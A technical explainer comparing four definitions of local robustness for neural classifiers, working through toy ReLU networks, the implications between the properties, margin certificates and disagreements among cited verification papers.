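# Four definitions of local robustness for neural classifiers: label constancy, minimum confidence, output similarity and Lipschitz bounds

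## What a local robustness property says, and the four versions of it

A classifier is locally robust at an input if small changes to that input leave its answer the same, or nearly the same. People who train neural networks and people who try to prove theorems about them have made "nearly the same" precise in at least four ways: the label stays fixed, the correct class keeps some minimum confidence, the output scores stay close to their original values, or the scores change at most in proportion to the change in the input. A network can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another at the same input, so the claim that it "is robust" means little without the definition checked and the numbers used.

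A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this layer by layer. In the standard account, given by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are called logits and written N(x). The label is the class with the largest logit, argmax N(x), and the margin is that logit minus the largest other logit.

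Logits can be any real numbers. Many networks end with a softmax step, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The softmax value of a class is the network's confidence in that class. It looks like a probability, but a network that outputs 0.9 need not be right nine times out of ten. (Katz and colleagues use "confidence" for the raw output score, so a reader has to check which of the two a given paper means.)

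Interest in robustness grew rapidly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for tiny changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. They found such a change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was much less effective, even when it was far larger. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The definitions below all begin with "for every input" because an average over random perturbations would miss adversarial examples.

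A local robustness property covers every input in a perturbation ball, which is the set of inputs within distance ε of a data point x̂, called the seed input. The distance depends on a norm, a rule that turns the coordinate differences between two inputs into one length. The maximum norm (L∞) takes the largest absolute difference, the Euclidean norm (L2) takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the sum norm (L1) adds up the absolute differences.

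Training means adjusting the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. Gradient descent does this by computing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and taking a small step downhill. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a seed and a property and, without changing the weights, either proves the property for every input in the ball, finds a counterexample, or gives up. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. Complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so running times can increase sharply as networks grow. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network that the proof is about, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, which computes in floating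 point.

### Where the definitions came from

Szegedy and colleagues' paper refuted an assumption that was a rough, early version of the minimum-confidence definition. They wrote that people had taken for granted that a network assigns a high probability to the correct class for every input close enough to a training example.

The first formal versions concerned only labels. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) defined a network as robust at a point if every input within maximum-norm distance ε gets the same label as that point. The network's *pointwise robustness* there is the smallest ε at which this fails (strictly, the infimum). They wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular attack, because a digit classifier they retrained on adversarial examples from an existing search algorithm appeared more robust when measured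 with that algorithm, but not when measured with their own more accurate one.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, brought the same idea to verification. They asked whether an individual decision stays the same within a region around the image, and let the user choose the region and the norm. They explicitly assumed that a human would put every point of the region in the same class. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, tested the property at five arbitrary input points on a network for aircraft collision avoidance.

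Katz and colleagues, who had built that solver, soon became dissatisfied with checking labels, because near a boundary between two classes even a tiny perturbation may legitimately change the label. They proposed comparing scores instead, requiring every class's score within the ball to differ from its value at the seed by less than a set tolerance. (In their notation δ is the input radius and ε the output tolerance, the reverse of the convention used below.) They ran the check on a collision-avoidance network at five points with the input radius fixed at 0.018. Three points passed at all the tolerances they tried. At the other two, the verdict depended on the tolerance chosen, since one failed at 0.01 and passed at 0.02, and the other passed only at 0.03.

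The four-way classification comes from Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, which appeared at the verification conference CAV in 2022. They started from training methods and identified the logical property each one implicitly trained for. Different families of methods aimed at different properties, even though all of them were called robustness.

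### The four properties

In the formulas below, x̂ is the seed, y is its correct class, N(x) is the vector of logits, and p_y(x) is the softmax confidence in class y. ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies". All four formulas have the same left-hand side, which limits x to the ball, but they differ in what they require there.

**Label constancy**, with the single parameter ε:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax N(x) = y

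The property holds when every input within ε of the seed gets the label y. Casadio and colleagues call this classification robustness (CR). It does not limit how close the second-highest class score can be to the score for y.

**Minimum confidence**, with parameters ε and η:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ p_y(x) ≥ η

The minimum-confidence definition requires every input within ε of the seed to get a confidence of at least η in the correct class. Casadio and colleagues call this strong classification robustness (SCR). They took it from Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019), who used a threshold of 0.52 in *DL2*, a system that translates logical constraints into loss functions. The word "strong" fits only when η is above one half, because with three or more classes the correct class can have a confidence of 0.4 and still rank second.

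**Output similarity**, with parameters ε and δ:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Output similarity requires every input within ε of the seed to produce scores within δ of the seed's scores. The formula uses neither the label nor the correct class, so the definition also makes sense for networks that output a steering angle or a price. Casadio and colleagues call it standard robustness (SR).

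**Lipschitz robustness**, with parameters ε and L:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖

Lipschitz robustness allows the scores to differ from the seed's scores by at most L times the input's distance from the seed. Output similarity allows the same difference δ everywhere in the ball, but here the allowance shrinks as the input gets closer to the seed. Halfway to the edge, the scores may differ by half as much as at the edge, and very near the seed they may hardly differ at all. Casadio and colleagues use the same name, abbreviated LR.

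Papers use these names differently, so a paper's formula is a safer guide to its meaning than the name. Bastani and colleagues use "robust" to mean label constancy, while *Logic of Differentiable Logics Towards a Uniform Semantics of DL* uses "robustness property" only for output similarity and cites Casadio and colleagues for the alternatives.

### Three networks with the same end points

A very small example is enough to show how the properties come apart. Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and one real number x as its input. The seed is 0, its correct class is A, and the ball is |x| ≤ 1. The logit of B is 0 for every input. The logit of A depends on the network:

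- **Gradual:** 2 − 1.5·ReLU(x)
- **Early:** 2 − 15·ReLU(x) + 15·ReLU(x − 0.1)
- **Late:** 2 − 6·ReLU(x − 0.75)

For negative x every ReLU term is 0, so in all three networks the logit of A stays at 2 on the left half of the ball. On the right half it falls from 2 to 0.5, and the networks differ only in where it falls. In Gradual, it falls evenly from x = 0 to x = 1. In Early, it falls between x = 0 and x = 0.1, then stays at 0.5 because the second ReLU term cancels the slope of the first. In Late, it stays at 2 until x = 0.75, then falls between there and x = 1.

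With B's logit at 0, the confidence in A is e^a / (e^a + 1), where a is A's logit. That gives 0.881 at the seed and 0.622 once A's logit has finished falling. Halfway along, at x = 0.5, Gradual's confidence in A is 0.777, Early's is already 0.622, and Late's is still 0.881.

Label constancy holds for all three networks because A's logit never goes below 0.5 and B's stays at 0, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the ball. Minimum confidence with η = 0.6 also holds for all three, since the lowest confidence in the ball is 0.622. The largest shift in the logits is 1.5 for each network, so output similarity holds with δ = 1.5 and fails with any smaller δ.

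Gradual and Late satisfy Lipschitz robustness with L = 1.5, but Early does not. Gradual's logit shifts by exactly 1.5x at each positive x, which equals the allowance. Late's shift is 0 up to x = 0.75 and 6(x − 0.75) after that. Dividing the latter by x gives 6 − 4.5/x, which increases with x and reaches 1.5 only at the edge of the ball, x = 1, so Late stays within the bound. Early's logit has already shifted by 1.5 at x = 0.1, where the allowance is 0.15. Early breaks the bound at every x strictly between 0 and 1, and would need L = 15 to pass.

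| Property | Decisive quantity | Gradual | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label constancy | smallest margin | 0.5, holds | 0.5, holds | 0.5, holds |
| Minimum confidence, η = 0.6 | lowest confidence in A | 0.622, holds | 0.622, holds | 0.622, holds |
| Output similarity, δ = 1.5 | largest shift from the seed's logits | 1.5, holds | 1.5, holds | 1.5, holds |
| Lipschitz robustness, L = 1.5 | largest shift divided by distance from the seed | 1.5, holds | 15, fails | 1.5, holds |

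Label constancy, minimum confidence and output similarity depend only on the worst point of the ball, wherever it lies, so they do not capture a difference that could matter in use. Early is at its lowest confidence on 45% of the ball, from 0.1 to 1, whereas Gradual and Late reach that value at only one point, on the edge.

Something like Early's shape occurs in practice, though it may look contrived. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured how fast the outputs of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, change around individual samples. The rate was large only in a small neighbourhood of each sample and fell quickly outside it.

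### Choices the formulas leave open

Two people can agree on a formula from the list and still check different things. There are four places where this happens.

**The label.** The formula for label constancy above uses y, the label from the dataset, as do Casadio and colleagues and *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for Vehicle, a language for writing neural network specifications. Bastani and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) instead compare the network's label for each input with its label for the seed, argmax N(x̂). The two conditions are equivalent when the network classifies the seed correctly. When it misclassifies the seed, the true-label condition fails because the seed itself lies in the ball, but the own-label condition may still hold. For example, if the correct class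 at x = 0 were B, Gradual, Early and Late would fail the true-label condition but pass the own-label one, because they would give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues note that certificates in general establish that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

The choice also changes what the percentage of passing seeds measures. Under the true-label version, a network with 90% accuracy on some dataset can pass at no more than 90% of the seeds, however stable it is. Some authors combine accuracy and stability deliberately. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that an input is both correctly classified and robust, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) assigns a robustness radius of zero to any misclassified sample. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses separate notation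 for two properties, one requiring every point in the ball to receive a label fixed in advance and the other requiring only that every point receive the same label.

Output similarity also has a true-label variant, which measures distance from the target vector instead of from N(x̂). On softmax outputs the target for class A is (1, 0). At the bottom of the fall, the running example's outputs are (0.622, 0.378), which in the maximum norm are 0.378 from the target but only 0.258 from the outputs at the seed. With δ = 0.3, the networks therefore satisfy the original property but not the true-label variant. Casadio and colleagues argue for comparing with the network's own output, so that a loss built from the property does not penalize a network for being stable but wrong. They add that this does not work for minimum confidence, because finding the network's own top class requires argmax, the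 operation the property was meant to avoid in training. This is less of an obstacle for a verifier, since the seed is fixed and running the network on it once gives the label.

**Logits or softmax probabilities.** Minimum confidence is a statement about confidence only when it is applied to softmax outputs. Output similarity and Lipschitz robustness can be applied to either logits or softmax outputs, and the results can differ sharply. If a perturbation adds 10 to every logit, the softmax outputs do not change, but output similarity on the logits fails for any δ below 10. Softmax outputs also change little when the margin between logits stays large. If A's logit falls from 20 to 10 while B's stays at 0, the confidence in A drops by less than 0.0001. A threshold is therefore meaningless without its scale, and papers do not always use the same scale throughout. Casadio and colleagues assume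 a softmax layer in their theoretical comparison. Their experimental networks instead clamp each output score to the interval from −100 to 100, so a score of 0.52 is not a confidence of 52%. They do this because verifiers such as Marabou, which they used, cannot handle softmax.

The input norm sets the shape of the ball, so the same ε can describe very different sets of images. In a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 pixel values, ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm lets every pixel shift by 0.1 at once, a Euclidean distance of 2.8. If all pixels shift equally, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 allows each a shift of less than 0.004. Vehicle's tutorial also requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, so that any counterexample is a valid image.

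The choice of norm also matters for outputs. In the running example, only one logit changes, so the distance between the logit vectors is 1.5 in every common norm. Both softmax outputs change by 0.258, however, so the distance between the softmax vectors is 0.258 in the maximum norm, 0.365 in the Euclidean norm and 0.517 in the sum norm. The change is therefore within a tolerance of 0.3 in the maximum norm but exceeds it in the other two.

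**Ties and strict inequalities.** If two classes share the largest logit, argmax does not name a unique class. Katz and colleagues assign a label only when its score is strictly larger than all others, so a tied input has no label. Vehicle also uses a strict inequality. Bastani and colleagues use "at least as large", so a tied input satisfies the constraint for both labels. Wurm's encoding of label constancy also accepts a tie, because it requires only that no other logit exceed the wanted class's logit. Gradual would have a tie if the ball had radius 4/3, because A's logit is exactly 0 at that distance.

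Exact ties are rare in large networks. Equality with a threshold is more common in textbook examples, where whether the property holds depends on whether the inequality is strict. In the running example the shift equals δ = 1.5, which the formula with ≤ permits. But the solver query that Katz and colleagues describe searches for a shift of at least the tolerance, so it would report a counterexample for all three networks.

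### Distance from the seed, or between any two points

Lipschitz robustness borrows its name from a condition in analysis that is more demanding. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Brau and colleagues define it this way, over the whole input space. Restricting both points to the perturbation ball gives a local version. The smallest L that satisfies it is the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate of change between any two points in the ball. Casadio and colleagues define Lipschitz robustness with one of the two points fixed at the seed x̂. A bound L on the local Lipschitz constant therefore implies Lipschitz robustness with the same L (by setting x′ = x̂), but the reverse implication does not hold.

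Wurm gives an extreme example, in which f(x) is x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational, and the seed is 0. Since f(0) = 0 and |f(x)| is never more than |x|, the function is Lipschitz robust at 0 with L = 1, for every radius. Yet it is continuous only at 0. Every other point a, however close to the seed, has both rational and irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the function jumps between values near a and 0. In any ball around the seed, therefore, no finite L bounds the function's rate of change between all pairs of points.

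A ReLU network cannot compute this function, because its outputs are always continuous. But Late shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Its steepest rate of change measured from the seed is 1.5, the same as Gradual's, but between 0.75 and 1 the logit falls by 1.5 over a distance of 0.25, a rate of 6. The local Lipschitz constants are 1.5 for Gradual, 15 for Early and 6 for Late. Late passes the test anchored at the seed because that test divides the drop by the full distance from the seed, including the long flat stretch before the drop. Small changes to an input of 0.9 move the logit four times as fast as L = 1.5 would suggest.

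Gradual has equal values under both measures only because its logit is a straight line on the right half of the ball. If we use its softmax outputs instead, in the maximum norm, the rate measured from the seed is 0.258 and the steepest rate inside the ball is about 0.353. The steepest rate occurs at the edge, where the softmax curve is steeper than at the seed.

If the seed-anchored condition holds at every possible seed, Wurm notes that it is the same as ordinary Lipschitz continuity, whatever the radius. For two points further apart than ε, we can divide the straight line between them into steps shorter than ε and treat the start of each step as a new seed. Each step changes the output by at most L times its length, so the total change is at most L times the whole distance. Checking the condition on a finite dataset does not establish Lipschitz continuity, because it limits the outputs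 at other inputs only by their distance from nearby seeds.

A specification can use the word "Lipschitz" and still check a different condition. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) verifies a local property with a parameter named after Lipschitz, but compares the shift in output with one fixed bound for the whole ball. The paper notes that this is effectively output similarity. A counterexample to it also violates Lipschitz robustness with the corresponding constant, but a network can pass the check and still violate Lipschitz robustness. Early would pass this kind of check with a bound of 1.5, even though, right next to the seed, its logit falls ten times faster than Gradual's.

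## Which property implies which

One property implies another if every network that satisfies the first at a seed also satisfies the second at that seed, so a single counterexample refutes an implication. Whether an implication holds can depend on the parameters, because a loose Lipschitz bound allows output changes that exceed a tight similarity tolerance. Each implication below includes the parameter values it requires. Distances between outputs are in the maximum norm unless stated otherwise.

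### Lipschitz robustness and output similarity

Lipschitz robustness with parameters ε and L implies output similarity with the same ε and with δ = Lε. For every x in the ball,

‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖ ≤ L·ε

The left inequality is the Lipschitz robustness condition, and the right one holds because x lies within ε of the seed. The argument works for any output norm, as long as both properties use the same one.

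Casadio and colleagues give this implication and call Lipschitz robustness the strictly stronger constraint. That is correct when δ = Lε, but their experiments used ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10. With these values, Lipschitz robustness limits the shift in the scores to 1 at the edge of the ball, a tenth of what their similarity property allows. Any difference they found between networks trained for the two properties may therefore be partly due to this difference in limits.

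The converse does not hold, because Early satisfies output similarity with δ = 1.5 on the ball of radius 1 but does not satisfy Lipschitz robustness with L = 1.5.

Casadio and colleagues also make the stronger claim that some models satisfy output similarity but do not satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any L, since for any fixed L one can move x so close to the seed that the inequality fails. This is true if the model can be any function. An example is f(x) = √|x| with the seed at 0 and ε = 1. The output stays within 1 of its value at the seed, so output similarity holds with δ = 1. But the change in output divided by the distance from the seed is 1/√|x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. With L = 100, the inequality fails at every non-zero x within 0.0001 of the seed. With a larger L, it still fails, but only at points closer to the seed.

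A ReLU network cannot behave like this, because each linear layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor and a ReLU never increases it. The whole network therefore multiplies distances by at most the product of the layers' factors. Brau and colleagues make the same point for every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers. The clamp at the end of Casadio and colleagues' experimental networks does not increase distances either, so those networks also have a finite L at every seed. In a ReLU network the output shift must shrink as the input distance shrinks, whereas Casadio and colleagues' argument assumes that it stays large.

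The product of the layers' factors is only an upper bound on the smallest valid L. Early's first layer has a factor of 1 and its output layer a factor of 30 (15 for each ReLU term), so the product gives L = 30, although L = 15 is enough. Brau and colleagues warn that this estimate is typically far too pessimistic for trained networks.

A weaker version of the claim does survive for ReLU networks. Early belongs to a family in which A's logit falls by 1.5 over a distance w:

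2 − (1.5/w)·ReLU(x) + (1.5/w)·ReLU(x − w)

The earlier example is the case w = 0.1. Every member of the family with w between 0 and 1 satisfies output similarity with δ = 1.5, but needs L = 1.5/w, which is 1,500 when w = 0.001. Each network therefore has a finite L, but δ does not determine how large it is. A specification that fixes L in advance will always exclude some networks that satisfy output similarity.

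Lipschitz robustness is equivalent to output similarity at every radius r up to ε, with tolerance Lr. If the output shifts by at most Lr on each ball of radius r, then any x at distance r from the seed satisfies the Lipschitz inequality. Conversely, if every x within ε of the seed satisfies the inequality, then the output shifts by at most Lr on each of these balls.

### Minimum confidence and label constancy

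Label constancy and minimum confidence restrict the output at each input separately, without comparing it with the output at the seed, so it is enough to study single output vectors. If a vector satisfies one condition but violates the other, a network that outputs that vector for every input has the first property and lacks the second on any ball.

If the outputs are softmax values, minimum confidence with η > 1/2 implies label constancy. At every input in the ball, the correct class y has confidence of at least η, so the other classes together have at most 1 − η, which is below 1/2. None of them can match y, so the label is y throughout the ball.

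The implication from label constancy to minimum confidence is much weaker. With m classes, label constancy in general guarantees only η = 1/m, because the confidences average 1/m and the largest is at least the average. With ten classes, the guaranteed confidence is only 0.1. For example, a three-class network that outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) everywhere, with the first class correct, always gives the right label. Its confidence of 0.40 is above the guaranteed 1/3 but fails a threshold of 0.52.

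With two classes, label constancy and minimum confidence with η = 0.5 are nearly equivalent, because the class with the larger confidence has more than one half. With a higher threshold, label constancy no longer implies minimum confidence. Gradual, Early and Late all keep the label A, but their confidence drops to 0.622, so they would fail minimum confidence with η = 0.7.

The logit margin makes the relation more precise. The ratio of two softmax values is e raised to the difference between their logits. If y has confidence of at least η, any rival has at most 1 − η, so the margin is at least ln(η/(1 − η)). For η = 0.52, the threshold in *DL2*, this is a margin of 0.08, barely more than label constancy requires. Going the other way, a margin of κ guarantees a confidence of at least

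1 / (1 + (m − 1)·e^(−κ))

For a given margin, confidence is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place. With ten classes, guaranteeing a confidence of 0.52 therefore requires a logit margin of about 2.28. An output of 0.46 for the correct class and 0.06 for each of the nine others has a margin of 2.04, so its label is unlikely to change, but its confidence is below the 0.52 threshold. This can happen because minimum confidence depends on the combined probability of all the other classes, while label constancy depends only on the strongest one.

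### Which of the two is stronger on raw logits

The proof above relies on softmax values adding up to 1. Logits have no fixed sum, so neither property implies the other when the threshold applies to logits. Suppose A is the correct class and its logit must be at least 0.52. The logits (3, 5) for A and B meet this threshold but give the label B, while (0.1, −1) give the label A but fall below the threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because B's logit can always be higher than A's, and A can have the highest logit however low that logit is.

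Casadio and colleagues call minimum confidence a stronger property than label constancy. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author with that work, ranks the two in the opposite order. It introduces a new differentiable logic, a way of translating logical constraints into losses, and tests it on several constraints, including these two.

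Casadio et al. and Flinkow et al. disagree because they use the name "strong classification robustness" for two different formulas. Casadio et al. assume a softmax layer, and their ranking is correct for softmax outputs when η is above one half. Flinkow et al. define the property as a lower bound on the correct class's logit. They argue that this bound restricts only one logit and does not prevent the label from changing, which the vector (3, 5) confirms. But label constancy would be the stronger property only if it also implied the logit bound. The vector (0.1, −1) shows that it does not, so neither property is stronger on logits.

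The thresholds in Flinkow and colleagues' experiments, 0.7 for handwritten digits and 0.6 for pictures of clothing, look like probabilities safely above one half, but they apply to logits, because the networks end in a linear layer with ten outputs. One half has no special meaning on that scale. In a two-class example, adding 1 to both logits turns (0.1, −1) into (1.1, 0), which passes either threshold, although the label and the softmax confidences stay the same. Adding a large enough constant to every output bias would likewise make a network pass on a bounded set of inputs without changing its decisions. This may partly explain why the networks in the experiments satisfied the logit bound much more often than label constancy, but a property that is easier to satisfy in training is not necessarily logically weaker.

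The same problem affects the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, whose networks output clamped scores instead of softmax scores. They report that training for the threshold improved label constancy only slightly, and they present this as confirming the theory. The result is informative about training, but it cannot confirm the implication, which does not hold for these networks.

### Small shifts that change the label, large shifts that do not

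Output similarity and Lipschitz robustness limit how far the scores shift, while label constancy and minimum confidence limit where they end up. Casadio and colleagues conclude that no property in one group implies a property in the other. They illustrate this with two hypothetical images of handwritten digits, which the network labels 7 with 85% and 51% confidence. For each image, they imagine one perturbation that changes the confidence slightly and another that changes it a lot.

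The results below for the four cases assume that the digit 9 has all the remaining confidence and that the similarity tolerance on the softmax outputs is δ = 0.1.

| Confidence in 7 at the seed | After the perturbation | Label after | Label constancy | Output similarity, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 7 | respected | respected |
| 85% | 45% | 9 | violated | violated |
| 51% | 91% | 7 | respected | violated |
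| 51% | 49% | 9 | violated | respected |

Label constancy and output similarity agree on the clear image but disagree on two perturbations of the ambiguous one. A rise from 51% to 91% does not change the label but far exceeds the tolerance, while a drop from 51% to 49% changes the label but is well within the tolerance. Neither property therefore implies the other when both are applied to the same outputs.

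Casadio and colleagues prefer output similarity for this reason. They think the network should have low confidence on the ambiguous image, so label constancy misses a fault when the confidence suddenly rises to 91%, and wrongly reports the harmless change from 51% to 49%. This assumes that somebody uses the confidence. If a system acts on the label alone, only the drop to 49% changes its behaviour.

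This incomparability holds for a fixed network, but Wurm shows how to convert either property into the other by adding layers. To express output similarity as label constancy, the new network outputs every difference N(x)ᵢ − N(x̂)ᵢ, the negative of each difference, and a constant δ. The constant is the largest output (ties allowed) throughout the ball exactly when no logit shifts by more than δ there, which is output similarity for the original network. To express label constancy as output similarity, the added layers sum ReLU(N(x)ᵢ − N(x)_y) over all classes i. This sum is 0 exactly when no class scores higher than y. Label constancy then means that the sum is 0 at the seed and stays 0 throughout the ball, which is output similarity with δ = 0 plus a check at the seed.

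### The margin certificate

Output similarity also implies label constancy if the seed has the correct label and its margin is above 2δ. This link between the two groups needs no extra layers. In Casadio and colleagues' clear image, for example, a confidence of 85% leaves at most 15% for any rival, and a tolerance of 0.1 cannot close that gap.

*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on predictions that are correct but easily overturned, contains a short proof. If every score shifts by at most δ, the score of y falls by at most δ. Every other score rises by at most δ, so the largest of them does too. The margin is the difference between the two, and therefore falls by at most 2δ:

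margin at x ≥ margin at the seed − 2δ

If the margin was above 2δ before the perturbation, it remains positive afterward, and y is still the only class with the highest score. The proof works for both logits and softmax probabilities, provided that δ and the margin are on the same scale. In the digit example, the clear image has a probability margin of 0.70 and the ambiguous one has a margin of 0.02. With δ = 0.1, the condition requires a margin above 0.20. The clear image meets it, so no perturbation that keeps the scores within the tolerance can change its label.

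Since Lipschitz robustness implies output similarity with δ = Lε, it also implies label constancy if the seed margin is above 2Lε. This makes margin/(2L) a safe radius, meaning that the label cannot change at any smaller distance from the seed, as long as L is valid out to that distance. Once L is known, this guarantee, called the margin certificate, takes one run of the network on the seed to compute the margin.

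The certificate goes back at least to *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), in which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama used the relationship between Lipschitz constants and margins to compute a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that could change a network's classification. Earlier certification methods made strong assumptions about the network's structure and needed a lot of computation, and they wanted a method that would work for large and complicated networks.

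Theorems of this kind usually assume a Lipschitz constant for all pairs of inputs. But the proof only compares inputs with the seed, so the weaker, seed-anchored property of Casadio and colleagues is enough. For Late, for instance, L can be 1.5 on the ball of radius 1 instead of 6, its steepest rate. This helps little in practice if the available method for computing L bounds the rate between all pairs.

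#### The factor in front of L

The factor 2 belongs to the maximum norm, which allows the top score to fall by the full δ while a rival rises by the full δ. In the Euclidean norm the two changes have to share the budget. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the rival by δ/√2 each, which reduces the margin by √2·δ. In the sum norm, whatever one score uses is no longer available to the other, and the margin falls by at most δ. For the p-norm in general, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the condition, which it credits to earlier work by Li, as

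2^((p−1)/p)·L·ε < margin

This gives factors of 1, √2 and 2 for the sum, Euclidean and maximum norms. Brau and colleagues express the same certificate as a radius, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the Euclidean case. The factor depends on the output norm. The perturbation ball may use a different norm, but L must then bound the ratio of output distance in the output norm to input distance in the ball's norm.

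*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) misstates the maximum-norm condition as margin > Lε/2 (with K for L), which requires only a quarter of the necessary margin. A two-class network with the logits (1 − x, x) is a counterexample. It is Lipschitz with L = 1, and at the seed 0 its logits are (1, 0), so the margin is 1. For ε = 1 the printed condition holds, because 1 > 1/2, but at x = 0.9 the logits are (0.1, 0.9) and the label has changed. The intended condition was perhaps margin/2 > Lε.

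This network also shows that the factor cannot be lower than 2, because the certificate gives a radius of 1/2 and the label changes immediately beyond it. At x = 1/2, the logits tie. Brau and colleagues include the boundary of the certified radius in their statement, so the inequality has to be strict if the definition of the label excludes ties.

#### Classifiers that work on an embedding

A Lipschitz bound can also imply label constancy without a margin. Many classifiers first map the input to an embedding, a vector of learned features, and then assign a label to that vector in a second stage. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) shows that if the embedding is Lipschitz with constant L, and the second stage's label is constant within a radius r of an input's embedding, then the whole classifier's label is constant within r/L of that input. This follows because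 two inputs at most r/L apart have embeddings at most r apart. For example, if r is 0.8 and L is 4, the guaranteed input radius is 0.2.

The implication requires a proven L, which the paper's training method does not provide. The method penalises violations of a desired L between training samples and sampled neighbours, but the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee the constant. Dividing by the desired L can therefore overstate the safe radius.

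### Minimum confidence and similar probabilities

On softmax outputs, minimum confidence with threshold η always implies output similarity with δ = 1 − η, so the claim that no implication crosses between the groups is too strong for these two properties. The confidence in y lies between η and 1 at every input in the ball, including the seed, so it cannot shift by more than 1 − η. The confidence in each other class lies between 0 and 1 − η, so the same limit applies. The proof makes no assumption about the seed.

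A minimum confidence of η implies output similarity with δ = 1 − η, so a higher threshold gives a tighter tolerance. A threshold of 0.9 gives δ = 0.1, which is useful. The usual threshold of 0.52 gives δ = 0.48, which lets the confidence rise from 0.52 to 1. For δ below 1 − η, the implication can fail. For example, a network whose confidence rises from 0.55 at the seed to 0.95 elsewhere satisfies the threshold of 0.52 but not output similarity with δ = 0.1.

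Conversely, output similarity with tolerance δ implies minimum confidence η if the seed's confidence is at least η + δ, because the confidence can fall by at most δ. Without this condition, the implication can fail. For example, a network that always gives the correct class a confidence of 0.2 has constant outputs but fails any threshold above 0.2. For Gradual, Early and Late, the bound is tight. Their confidence starts at 0.881 and shifts by at most 0.258, so it cannot fall below 0.622 (calculated from unrounded figures), which is the lowest value they reach.

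A similarity bound on the logits has to be converted first. The odds of a class, its confidence divided by the combined confidence of the others, equal e^(N(x)ᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over the other classes. If each logit shifts by at most δ, the numerator and the denominator each change by a factor of at most e^δ, and the odds by a factor of at most e^(2δ). A change of that size has the greatest effect on a confidence when it carries it from just below one half to the same distance above, and the difference is then

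(e^δ − 1) / (e^δ + 1)

So logit similarity with δ = 0.1 implies probability similarity with a tolerance of about 0.05. With δ = 1.5, as in the running example, the formula gives 0.635, well above the actual shift of 0.258, because it allows for the worst starting point and for changes in both logits. Probability similarity gives no bound on logit changes, because adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

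### The certificate applied to the three networks

At the seed, the logits of Gradual, Early and Late are (2, 0), so the margin is 2. All three satisfy output similarity with δ = 1.5, but the margin would have to be above 3 for this to guarantee a constant label. The Lipschitz version of the test also fails for all three, because 2Lε is 3 for Gradual and Late and 30 for Early, even with the seed-anchored values of L. All three networks nevertheless keep the label A throughout the ball, so failing the margin test does not establish whether a network's label changes.

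The test fails here because it allows for B's logit rising by as much as A's falls, but in these networks B's logit never changes. Bounding the difference between the two logits directly fixes this. Let D(x) be A's logit minus B's. At the seed, D is 2, and A keeps the label as long as D stays above 0. If D changes at a rate of at most L′, it is enough that L′ε is below 2, with no factor in front. For Gradual, L′ is 1.5, so the label stays A.

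Brau and colleagues mention the same idea for differentiable networks, where the largest gradient of the score difference replaces L times the norm factor. The bound derived in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* can be loose because the derivation bounds the Lipschitz constant of the margin by √2 times that of the whole network, and the margin's true constant can be much smaller.

Whether this also rescues Late depends on how one measures the rate. Measured from the seed it is 1.5, and Late passes. The steepest rate between any two points of the ball is 6, and with that value Late fails. Early fails either way, with a rate of 15. Yet if one drops rates altogether and applies output similarity to D, all three pass, since D never shifts by more than 1.5. A rate bound projects the steepest stretch across the whole ball, so a short, steep fall costs as much as a long one. (The sum norm gives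 the same result without any reference to D. Its factor is 1, and since only one logit moves, the total shift is also 1.5.)

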